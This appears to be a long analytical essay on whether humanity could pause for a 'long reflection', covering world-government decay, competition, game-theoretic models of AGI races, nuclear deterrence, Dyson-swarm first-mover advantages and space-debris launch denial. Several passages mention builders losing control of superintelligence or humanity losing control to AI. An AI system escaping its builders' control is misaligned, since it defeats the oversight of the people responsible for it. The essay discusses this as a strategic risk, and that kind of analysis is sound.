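In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson noted that large software systems become so tangled that programmers eventually discard them and start again. Legal codes also grow harder to change, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Ecosystems and competitive industries keep improving even though their members die, because new members replace them. A world government would have nothing outside it to replace it. Hanson left open whether global governance is more like an ageing firm or a healthy industry.

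If the government did rot, it might lose the power to enforce a pause long before the reflection ended. Hanson has worried both that a world government would collapse and that it would last forever. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he wrote that today's forms of government could not manage a whole world and probably would not last long if they tried. He was more afraid of a competent one. His example was futarchy, his own proposal, in which voters set goals and betting markets pick the policies. A world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself and please its residents might suppress every rival while its comfortable population shrank towards extinction.

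*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2023) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide tyranny could last because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its rulers could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. The strictest kind of long reflection would give them a rule against all change and a moral reason for keeping it.

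Advanced AI makes this more plausible than the history of empires suggests. As Assadi points out, values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems that enforced the law need not age, and their operators could restore an earlier version if the systems' goals drifted.

### Whether people reflect better without rivals

Removing competition might also make the reflection worse. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that war and commerce reward people who understand the world and weed out those who do not. Without that pressure, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or made their followers look good. If growth stopped as well, people could get richer only at someone else's expense, and they would use moral arguments to do so. Larks gives the example of Japan, which as far as Larks knows made no great intellectual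 advance during its centuries of isolation.

One closed country is weak evidence, and skill at war or trade doesn't necessarily bring moral insight. The Greek cities of Aristotle's time competed fiercely, yet he defended slavery. Larks answers that practical work trains habits of careful thought that people can apply to ethics. That is a reason to continue engineering and business during a period of reflection, but not a reason to rush to other stars.

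Larks also argues that two of MacAskill's safeguards could conflict. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggested that free migration would show which societies people prefer, but also that laws might stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. The United States and its allies may already be that powerful. If such laws made them close their borders, migration would no longer show where people wanted to live. Larks would prefer reflection to take place alongside growth and settlement.

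### Competition can choose the future too

If nobody restrains competition, it may settle the future before anyone has reflected. Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His main example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi objects that it was not really a mistake because nobody chose it.

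Assadi acknowledged in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, that nobody from that period left an account of their wishes. He offers farming as a plausible case, which is enough to show that competition could have such an effect.

Modern countries seem to have more freedom. Many of them, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. He gives two reasons why such freedom may not last. First, economies now grow faster than populations, but growth must slow if technology approaches its limits, and digital minds could copy themselves until each had barely enough to live on. Second, technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate institutions that are poorly suited to it, but competition would have time to do so if technology stopped changing.

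Competition may also change what the competitors value. Digital minds might evolve to love work, or even to stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete. This is a serious problem for the plan to claim resources now and decide their use later, because by the time the competitors could stop and choose, they might no longer want what they had set out to protect.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so large that a society could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of them, its probability is at least

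P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not assign probabilities to these. Someone who thought each was 60 percent likely should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 22 percent or more, leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

Unlike Hanson, Assadi thinks that unrestrained competition might itself be an existential catastrophe, though he leaves open how good or bad the result would be. He shares the fear of a world tyranny and suggests that coordination among many parties may be more promising. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated in this way in the 1970s. They divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They policed the scheme themselves, with no outside authority. But they could see each other's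 boats, and rivals spread across the solar system would find it much harder to monitor one another.

In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson says he thinks governments already converge on many policies without a world government because the elites who set policy share a culture. This makes collective choice easier, but he also thinks cultures improve by competing, so a single world culture will decay until others replace it. On this view, humanity cannot choose its future while it is divided, and if it unites, it will not stay united long enough to carry out its choice. However, Hanson gives no timescale for the decay, and a pause of a few decades might end well before it.

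### Competitors who would never agree to stop

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that call for different remedies. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so each has a reason to accept an enforceable agreement. The "locusts" he describes in his talk want growth for its own sake and have no such reason. The only protection against them is to stop anyone from creating them or keep them from becoming powerful.

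Carlsmith finds this remedy frightening. It might mean limits on reproduction, technology, military power and space settlement. He compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. People who asked for careful limits might instead get a totalitarian state, or something like a guild that keeps out newcomers and stops learning.

He also asks whether a world of locusts would be as empty as people assume. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious. He is more doubtful that hard competition would preserve pleasure, or kindness to the weak.

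Carlsmith therefore shares most of Hanson's fears about central control but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks wholly unrestrained competition could plausibly be terrible, so the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on values like the locusts'. Such restraint could never safely end, because someone might create locusts in any century. Hanson's warning about permanent enforcers is thus even more relevant to Carlsmith's proposal than to a pause, which is meant to end.

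### Whether the dispute is only about values

Some effective altruists replied that Hanson cares less than they do about preserving present human values. They pointed to *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of copied human brains that work extremely hard for bare subsistence. Hanson answered that this society would probably contain more of what he values than today's world does. He preferred it, even without restraints, to an eternal reflection. A reader suggested that a century of reflection followed by a restrained version of it would be better still, but Hanson doubted that the restraints would improve anything.

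Part of the disagreement is about how much reflection would improve the future. Suppose a temporary pause would make the future better by a fraction g, while a permanent one would lose nearly all the future's value, because most of that value lies in space. The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below g/(1 + g). That limit is 50 percent if reflection would double the future's value, about 9 percent if it would add a tenth, and about 0.1 percent if it would add one part in 1,000. Someone who expects no improvement, as Hanson seems to, should reject even a tiny risk of a permanent pause, whatever their values.

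Another reply was that people could adapt to a world without much change, because most of human history was static compared with the industrial era. If they could, that supports Hanson, because people who adapt easily to a static world may see little reason to leave it.

### A halt on a few acts

The strongest reply is that Ord never proposed stopping all change. He compared the reflection to the Renaissance, which spanned centuries and many fields. Defenders of a narrower halt would forbid only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and would allow those that are very hard to reverse. Hanson answered that, with enough effort and coordination, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, so this rule has no clear boundary. A treaty could avoid the problem by listing the forbidden acts, such as launching self-replicating probes towards other stars.

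Hanson's claim that a pause needs power over nearly everything mostly fails when applied to a short list of this kind. He allowed in his post that people might slow change in a few areas for limited times. One commenter on his argument added that no government could forbid a cure for ageing for a thousand years, because people want it for themselves. But the commenter thought very expensive technology with no clear selfish use might be easier to delay. Interstellar probes nearly fit that description.

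The list could be short and still require wide powers of inspection, since inspectors would have to catch every probe. The inspections might also be hard to trust. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for checking nuclear warheads that looked reliable but was designed to give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

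Hanson's point about ordinary change also applies, in a different form, to a narrow halt. Such a halt would leave people free to alter their cultures, their bodies and perhaps their minds while competition continued on Earth. The stars would remain unclaimed, but the people who eventually decided what to do with them might have values that nobody at the start would have endorsed.

The danger of a veto is the same however many acts the halt covers, because a rule that requires unanimous consent to lift is equally hard to lift whether it forbids one act or many.

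A short list also doesn't remove the risk that the enforcer becomes permanent. A body that can stop everyone else's launches could make the first launch itself, and whoever captured that body might take control of the stars unopposed. Part of this risk may arise even without a pause. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, concludes that a world system of governance would significantly reduce extinction risk. If governments build one for safety, they will face the problem of a permanent ruler before any reflection begins, and a pause would give that ruler another reason to stay in power.

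## Whether military rivalry makes a pause unsafe

A pause that stops only the setting of final goals leaves a country as well armed as before. The country could spend a century debating what to do with other galaxies while still building submarines and improving its AI. A pause in weapons and AI development is far more dangerous, because armed rivals get further ahead each year it lasts.

The worst result would be for a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate the world. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as decisive depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination is also harder than destruction, because the dominant power may have to withstand every later attack.

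A state that could dominate its rivals might choose not to. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even a state certain to win a war might lose trade, divert resources from its own growth or expose its cities to a few surviving nuclear missiles. These risks might allow a weak country to keep its independence, but it would depend on the leading state's restraint. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a binding promise of restraint, since international pressure would no longer work on the leading state.

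A country that keeps arming while it reflects faces the security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself alarm the other. The problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A missile shield protects its owner's cities but also makes it safer for the owner to attack. Rivals would see the same laboratories and factories whether or not the country had settled its final goals. They might worry even more about an undecided government, since it could conclude after long reflection that it ought to rule them.

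### Why rivals might race towards ruin

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) models two states that are close to launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people do. Both states care only about their average payoff, and the winner takes nearly everything. Launching costs I. With probability π, the AI is safe and its owner gains V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D, whichever of them launched it. The launching state's average payoff is therefore πV − (1 − π)D − I, and its rival's is −(1 − π)D.

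Suppose the AI has an even chance of being safe. A state loses 10 points by launching it and gains 60 if it is safe, but each state loses 100 if it causes a catastrophe. The state that launches can expect 30 − 50 − 10, or −30 points. Both states would be better off if neither launched, but a state that lets its rival launch can expect −50, so it would rather go first. If a catastrophe took 1,000 points from each state, launching would give an expected −480 and letting the rival launch −500. Going first would still be better by 20 points, because a state's expected loss from catastrophe is the same whichever state launches.

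In this example, going first beats coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 20 points, but launching has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the region would extend from 20 to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe makes states more likely to race against their own interests.

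Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that holds back can expect peace as long as its rival does too, so the harm from a catastrophe counts only against striking first. In Tan's model, a state that holds back expects its rival to launch its AI immediately and at the same risk, so the harm counts equally against launching and waiting, and cancels out. It would no longer cancel out if waiting gave both sides time to make AI safer, or persuaded the rival to wait as well, because the state that waited would then face less risk of catastrophe.

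Mistrust makes the race worse, because if each state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the danger of catastrophe becomes a reason to launch first. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while neither side is close to launching, but a trailing state that learned it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. Sharing the prize would help more, although in the example the loser would have to receive about 45 percent of it to eliminate the suicide region.

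### When holding back pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models an earlier stage, when both countries can still choose restraint. Each country decides whether to accelerate its AI development without knowing what the other will do. One country always reaches AGI first and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because the risk of catastrophe rises.

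A country gains by accelerating against a restrained rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where A and B are the values of first and second place, x is the slower country's chance of winning, and c is the shared loss from acceleration. If first place is worth 100 points, second place is worth 20, and the slower country has a 20 percent chance of winning, accelerating brings an expected gain of 24 points before subtracting c. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 24 and in an assurance game if it is above 24.

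Once one country accelerates, both bear c whatever the second does, so c cancels out of the second country's decision, as in Tan's model, and it gains 24 points by accelerating too. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether a country can still expect its rival to hold back, which depends on trust and inspection rather than on the size of the catastrophe.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, the usual assumptions behind such a race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They then describe three ways in which the race would threaten the states that joined it:

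- Rivals might attack a project before it was finished, because they would regard its success as a threat to their existence.
- The builders might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army, and hurrying would make this more likely.
- The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so a democracy that won the race might not remain one.

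In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to use cyberattacks or even missile strikes to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone. Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that such attacks, or threats of them, will delay AI development by at least six months.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with a game in which each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

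States that trust each other less might still race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

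The argument is persuasive against racing for a decisive advantage. It matters less if AI spreads gradually, because rivals could then keep up and, as Katzke and Futerman accept, the leader would probably not gain a decisive advantage.

### Which results apply after transformative AI

These models concern the race to build advanced AI, whereas the long reflection would begin after someone had built it. In Ord's plan, humanity would also have reduced existential risk to a low level by then. That would make the shared catastrophe in these models much less likely, but it would not remove the incentive to race. In RAND's model, if c falls to zero, accelerating is worthwhile whenever first place is worth more than second. In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears, but the prize needed to make going first worthwhile stays the same.

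Some later arms races could again threaten everyone. Tan suggests that weapons in space, autonomous weapons and engineered diseases might create the same incentives as AGI. Katzke and Futerman's warning about pre-emptive attack also applies to any later project that might bring a decisive advantage, such as a system able to disarm every nuclear rival.

Military competition after transformative AI might last for centuries without any single event to end it. We can apply the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' model to this competition if we replace the arrival of AGI with a decisive military breakthrough. Each country chooses one policy and keeps to it until the breakthrough comes. In the example above, with no shared catastrophe, restraint is stable if its yearly benefits exceed those of cheating by more than 24q/(1 − q) points, where q is the yearly chance of a breakthrough. That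 threshold is about a quarter of a point if q is 1 percent, and 24 points if q is 50 percent. A military pause would therefore be much easier to sustain once technology had matured and breakthroughs were rare.

In each model, states race because the winner would end up much better off than the loser. They would have less reason to race if the loser could still defend itself.

### Whether defence could be easier than attack

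*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes the offence-defence balance as how much attackers must invest to win compared with defenders. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, a country that starts out equal to its rival can stop expanding its forces and still defend itself after the rival's forces double once, but not after they double twice. If the attacker needs a thousand times the defender's strength, the country can still defend itself after nine doublings. At that ratio, a party with 1 percent of the world's military strength could hold out against everyone else combined.

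Nuclear weapons already give some small countries protection of this kind. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. This protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Fearon therefore thinks that even enormous economic growth from AI would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

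AI could end this protection if it let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the systems that control them, or intercept every missile. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani explained that destroying all the weapons at once would be very hard because some are on submarines. Submarines are quiet, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines to mislead them. If an attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of finding them all. A single surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads.

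Fearon is similarly doubtful about the other methods. A country can disconnect its nuclear control systems from outside networks, overwhelm missile defences with decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to trust a system that nobody had fully tested.

The main danger is a breakthrough that comes too quickly for others to respond. Winter-Levy noted that the United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War. Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, notes in her summary that very fast progress in AI could open similar windows of vulnerability. Mistaken beliefs could also be dangerous. Karl Mueller argues, in another chapter of the book that includes Fearon's, that a state might attack because it feared its rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if the rival was far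 from having that ability.

A country that paused to reflect would have to keep its defences up to date. Fearon thinks even a state without AGI would have many ways to preserve its deterrent, but most of them involve new equipment or better concealment. A country that stopped all military and AI research might not notice when its submarines became easy to find. If the reflecting country paused only its decisions about final goals, it could keep improving its defences, and it probably wouldn't have to match its rival's whole arsenal.

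The balance is less clear for other weapons. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better targeting would make deadlier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI may shift the balance unpredictably, since software that finds security flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology. Retaliation would not deter terrorists nobody could identify, so a reflecting country would also need vaccines, disease surveillance and secure computers.

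Countries without nuclear weapons would have to find protection elsewhere. A 2026 Forethought essay advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is advancing, and to use it to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. This would give them some of the security nuclear powers already have, but they would have to get this protection before their leverage disappeared.

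A party with a small share of the world's resources could thus reflect in reasonable safety if it maintained a secure deterrent. But deterrence works best for vital interests. Winter-Levy describes nuclear confrontations as contests of nerve, in which the side that cares more about the outcome has the advantage. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent its own overthrow, but hardly to stop a rival from claiming an uninhabited asteroid. A small nuclear power might therefore remain secure at home while its rivals took the resources of space or blocked its access to them.

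## Whether the first to industrialise the solar system takes most of it

In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson also considers a country that seizes unclaimed resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so he estimates that using all the Sun's energy could raise output a billionfold if raw materials did not run short.

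Davidson treats this as a route to dominance separate from superexponential growth. A country with a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms could use it to take more than 99.9 percent of the solar system's resources, and could then plausibly take control of everything beyond. But it might get far less if other countries were claiming resources at the same time.

Suppose each country takes resources in proportion to its economy, so that a country with 60 percent of world output gets 60 percent of the solar system. Its rivals would have good reason to insist on their shares, since a country that took everything could dominate them. This division would leave relative wealth unchanged, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country has 90 percent of world output only because its technology is ahead, the others will catch up once it reaches the limits of what technology can do.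 But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, they will still have far fewer resources after they match its technology.

For a country that pauses, when the solar system is divided may therefore matter more than how long the pause lasts. In the earlier example of superexponential growth, a country stopped for five years and later caught up with its rival, but at one point the rival's economy was 51 times as large. If the two had divided the solar system at that point in proportion to their economies, the country that paused would have permanently received about 2 percent of it.

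Alternatively, whoever industrialises the solar system first might take nearly all of it. A country with 60 percent of world output might then get more than 90 percent of the solar system, and a small lead would be enough for dominance. Davidson thinks this is plausible, partly because the leader might persuade others not to resist by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, but he does not try to settle the question.

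### How fast a swarm could grow

Jordan Stone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London, makes a more detailed case that the first mover would win. Stone divides the competition for humanity's long-term future into three stages. First, one party might gain control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, one party might gain control of the solar system with a Dyson swarm. If nobody does that either, the competition moves to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the outcome depends about 70 percent on the Earth stage, about 30 percent on the solar system stage, and hardly at all on the galactic stage, because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could stop everyone else from leaving.

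Stone's figures for the solar system come from a model in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). In the model, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes useful energy at Mercury, and a tenth of that energy goes to lifting material into space. Lifting takes about nine million joules per kilogram. Half of the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. The new collectors send back more energy, so the machines can lift more material.

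In this model the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and they remove most of its mass (99 percent, according to Stone) in the last four years. Armstrong and Sandberg think the details hardly matter, because any loop of this kind would dismantle the planet within a few cycles. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) gives a slower schedule for a swarm of simple mirrors, which would take about fifty years to build, with the project supplying most of its own needs after a decade or so.

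The slow start and fast finish favour the first mover. Stone calculates that after four years the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their initial area. If a company or country had started with $500 million, a rival that began four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. After five years the collectors would cover about 150 times their initial area, and the rival would have to spend $75 billion. It might not be able to build and launch that much equipment at any price. In another of Stone's examples, a small head start leaves the first mover with about five times as much energy as its rival after 36 years, near the end of construction. The first mover could then use lasers or missiles to destroy the rival's swarm.

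Stone's claim that even a thousandth of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than the Earth looks wrong. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so a thousandth of a swarm working at one-third efficiency would supply about 1.3 × 10^23 watts. That is roughly 700,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. The figure of 700 million fits a complete swarm. If Stone meant the energy that humanity now uses, about 2 × 10^13 watts, the ratio for a thousandth of a swarm would be more than six billion. On either reading, the owner of a small part of a swarm would have far more energy than everyone on Earth.

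### From a head start to a share of the Sun

If the machines mine 99 percent of the material in the last four years, the total mined grows a hundredfold in that time, or about threefold a year. We can use that rate to calculate how two parties would split the solar system if they started with equal investments and grew equally fast until the material ran out. Kokotajlo thinks that industry in space might double every month, so the table also shows that case.

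| Head start | Leader's share if industry triples every year | Leader's share if industry doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52% | 67% |
| 6 months | 63% | 98% |
| 1 year | 75% | more than 99.9% |
| 18 months | 84% | practically all |
| 4 years | 99% | practically all |

Davidson's two outcomes are therefore the ends of a range. Parties that start on the same day and invest in proportion to their economies get proportional shares, while a party that starts early enough takes nearly everything. The faster machines can multiply, the smaller the head start it needs. A larger economy can make up for a late start. At threefold annual growth, a country with nine times its rival's output could begin two years later and still get half.

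The table also distinguishes between the relative and absolute losses from waiting. The Sun should keep shining for about five billion years, so if everyone left its energy unused for 10,000 years, they would lose about two millionths of what remains. But a party that waited one year while an equal rival went ahead would lose half of what it could otherwise have had, even at the slower growth rate.

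These shares assume that growth stays equally fast until the end, which may be physically impossible on Mercury because of the heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, criticises this part of the model. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and the energy supply in the model is about ten times that. By a rough calculation, if only a tenth of the supply turned into heat on the planet during the last four years, each square metre of its surface would have to give off about three times as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves mention the difficulty of cooling the planet's core.

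Builders would gain less from a head start if they had to slow down. If industry doubled only every two years, a one-year head start would give a builder 59 percent of the total rather than 75 percent. Stone expects builders to use asteroids instead of Mercury, spreading the heat over many small, cold bodies. He thinks a full swarm would then take 20 to 60 years to build, but calls this range his subjective opinion.

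Stone suggests another reason why the first mover might not have to share. A party could shade its rival's collectors by building its own closer to the Sun. Each side would then move further in until its collectors could no longer shed their heat or began to melt, and the party with the best design would win. This would matter only late in the race, because when the first mover catches 1 percent of the sunlight, the other 99 percent is still free. But if the amount it caught tripled each year, the first mover would need only about four more years to take the rest.

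### Whether anyone would get a head start

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, agrees that a one-year head start would be decisive, and for that reason does not expect anyone to get one. He argues that anyone able to build self-replicating factories in space could also build them on Earth, and that everyone with the technology would be racing to expand. Waiting a year at such speeds would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century. Kokotajlo also thinks construction could go much faster than in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. A billion-kilogram colony that doubled every month could reach the mass of Mercury in about four years, leaving aside limits such as heat.

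If this objection is right, an accidental monopoly is less likely, but rivals would stay level only because none of them was willing to wait. A country that paused to reflect would fall behind, creating the gap that Kokotajlo expects everyone to avoid.

Stone replied that a gap could still arise. A mining company might already have equipment in space that it could use to build collectors. Other countries might be too busy competing for survival on Earth to invest in anything so distant, or one country might make an investment too large for any other to consider. Stone imagines one or two firms dominating asteroid mining, powering their mines with solar panels, and ending up about five years ahead of everyone else.

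Companies might take the first steps towards space industry for profit rather than to win a race for the Sun. In Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, the physicist Avi Parrack explains that computers in orbit could draw on stronger and almost constant sunlight. The business case depends on SpaceX's Starship rocket bringing launch costs down to about $100 per kilogram or less. A company that built orbital data centres would gain experience and equipment that might later be useful for building a swarm.

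Stone also gives only about a 20 percent chance that the first mover could keep its plans secret, and not for long. It could pass off its work as ordinary asteroid mining. Its collectors, only millimetres thick, would be nearly invisible if they were edge-on to the Earth, and it could work on the far side of the Sun, hidden by the glare. Another commenter found even that implausible, and compared the gap between today's research on space manufacturing and a self-replicating mining operation to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery factory. A country could close that gap quickly only with a programme larger than Apollo, which everyone would notice. A large swarm would also be detectable by its heat, since collectors radiate the energy they absorb as infrared light.

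Davidson raised a different doubt in reply to Stone, guessing that economies could grow so much on Earth that one country might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone industrialised space. The energy figures support this. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is nearly 9,000 times what humanity uses, so energy use could double about 13 times. Even if industry could use only a hundredth of that sunlight, there would be room for about six doublings, and a country that completed six while an equally large rival stood still would become 64 times as large as the rival.

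Stone accepted that space might not matter much, but pointed out that a weaker country could stop trying to catch up on Earth and put everything it had into space. It could then overtake the leader, because no economy on Earth can compete with a Dyson swarm. This is more plausible if the leader ignores space than if it watches its rivals closely. Stone conceded that a much more intelligent AI on Earth might defeat the owner of a swarm anyway. A country that paused to reflect would therefore be exposed in both stages, and one that stopped only its space programme could still lose the solar system to a much smaller rival.

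### Blocking the way to space with debris

A first mover would not have to outgrow its rivals if it could keep them on the ground. It could try to do this by filling the orbits near the Earth with debris, so that any rocket trying to leave would hit something. Forethought's research note *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Moorhouse, 2025) examines whether this could work.

Debris currently poses very little danger to a rocket bound for outer space, which passes through low orbit in about eight minutes, while satellites stay there for years. Moorhouse estimates that debris would destroy about one rocket in two million. The risk could rise greatly if collisions between satellites produced fragments that caused further collisions, a chain reaction known as Kessler syndrome. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, a rocket would then meet an average of 0.25 dangerous fragments on its way out. About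 78 percent of rockets would still survive, so a country would need only 28 percent more launches to get the same number through.

Someone who launched debris on purpose could do much more harm. If a rocket would hit E fragments on average, and any one of them would destroy it, its chance of getting through is e^(−E). At ten fragments, a country would need about 15,000 launches for an even chance that at least one succeeded. At a hundred, it would need about 2 × 10^43.

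By Moorhouse's formula, a saboteur would need about 60,000 tonnes of particles one millimetre across to reach ten fragments per launch. (The note gives 6,000 tons, apparently because of a slip in converting from kilograms.) That is about 30 times the mass of all payloads launched in 2024, or 400 Starship loads of 150 tonnes. Launching it at $1,000 a kilogram would cost $60 billion. If prices fell by 23 percent a year, as Moorhouse projects from past experience, the cost would drop to about $1.2 billion after 15 years, so expense might not prevent such sabotage for long.

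Shielding would probably protect a spacecraft from small debris. Spacecraft such as the International Space Station have a thin outer sheet that shatters small particles and a thicker wall behind it that stops the pieces. Moorhouse considers a two-gram fragment travelling at ten kilometres a second, which has as much energy as 24 grams of TNT. Stopping it would take a solid aluminium wall 4.6 centimetres thick, but only 0.66 centimetres behind an outer sheet. For a rocket the size of SpaceX's Falcon 9, which weighs about 30 tons without fuel, this reduces the weight of the shielding from about 75 tons to 10. The walls of rocket tanks are already about half a centimetre thick, so they would provide much of that shielding.

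Shielding also greatly reduces the number of rockets needed. Each additional fragment per launch nearly triples that number, and shielding that stops 99 percent of fragments reduces a hundred dangerous collisions to one. Moorhouse therefore thinks rockets would probably get through in the end, unless someone found a particle that could pierce such shields without breaking up.

A country that wanted space for itself would also have to send out machines that could build an industry without help from Earth before it closed the orbits behind them with debris. Other countries would see the hundreds of launches and could attack the launch sites or send up their own machines before the orbits closed. If the country was strong enough to hold them all off, it is unclear why it would need the debris. It could instead throw rock from a base on the Moon, but loose sand would mostly miss low orbit and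 would need three to six months to settle there, during which others could strike the base.

Debris would also hurt whoever had the most satellites. The United States had 12,436 in orbit in June 2026, 94 percent of them privately owned, according to the OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026). If the American government filled low orbit with debris, it would wreck its own companies' satellites and those it uses to watch for missiles.

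Other methods, which Moorhouse did not analyse, might be more effective, such as sabotaging launch sites or shooting down rockets as they climb. In a summary of the note, *Could space debris block access to outer space*, Moorhouse points out that armed forces already study how to stop nuclear missiles at that stage. A commenter suggested a network of armed satellites, which could fire down at slow, fragile rockets, while anyone attacking the satellites from the ground would have to shoot up through the atmosphere. But the satellites would be spread around the whole planet, so a country could launch its entire fleet from one place and try to overwhelm the few overhead.

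### A near-monopoly on launches

A country with nearly all of the world's launch capacity could build such a network first. In a podcast from Forethought (2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of that capacity once Starship is in service. The American government also plans to put interceptors in orbit for Golden Dome, its missile defence project. Parrack and Davidson ask whether the United States could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space.

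Launch site capacity limits such a lead. *SCRUBBED* (Colvin, Kim and Rao, 2026) reports that American demand has passed 180 orbital launches a year and is straining launch sites, which take years to develop. China may also narrow the gap. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China is able and willing to invest what it takes to create competitors to the leading American companies.

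Rivals could also fight back without matching American rockets. Parrack and Davidson consider jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers, and strikes on launch sites. Striking a launch site would be an act of war against a nuclear power, but a country that expected to lose the whole solar system might take the risk. It would be under even more pressure if the satellites that blocked its rockets could also stop its nuclear missiles. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but refrain from using them.

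The leader would have other advantages even if it never blocked a launch. Parrack and Davidson mention scarce orbital slots, more chances to test and improve designs, experience with robots in space, and the use of material already in space. This last advantage could make the others less important over time. Once factories in space can build more factories from asteroids, a country's share of launches from Earth affects only the initial size of its industry.

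We can use this to estimate how long the leader could pause alone and still start level with its rivals. Suppose the United States could launch 99 times as much equipment as its rivals, but paused while they began to build. If industry in space tripled every year, the rivals would need about four years to match the industry the United States could start with. If it doubled every month, they would need less than seven months.

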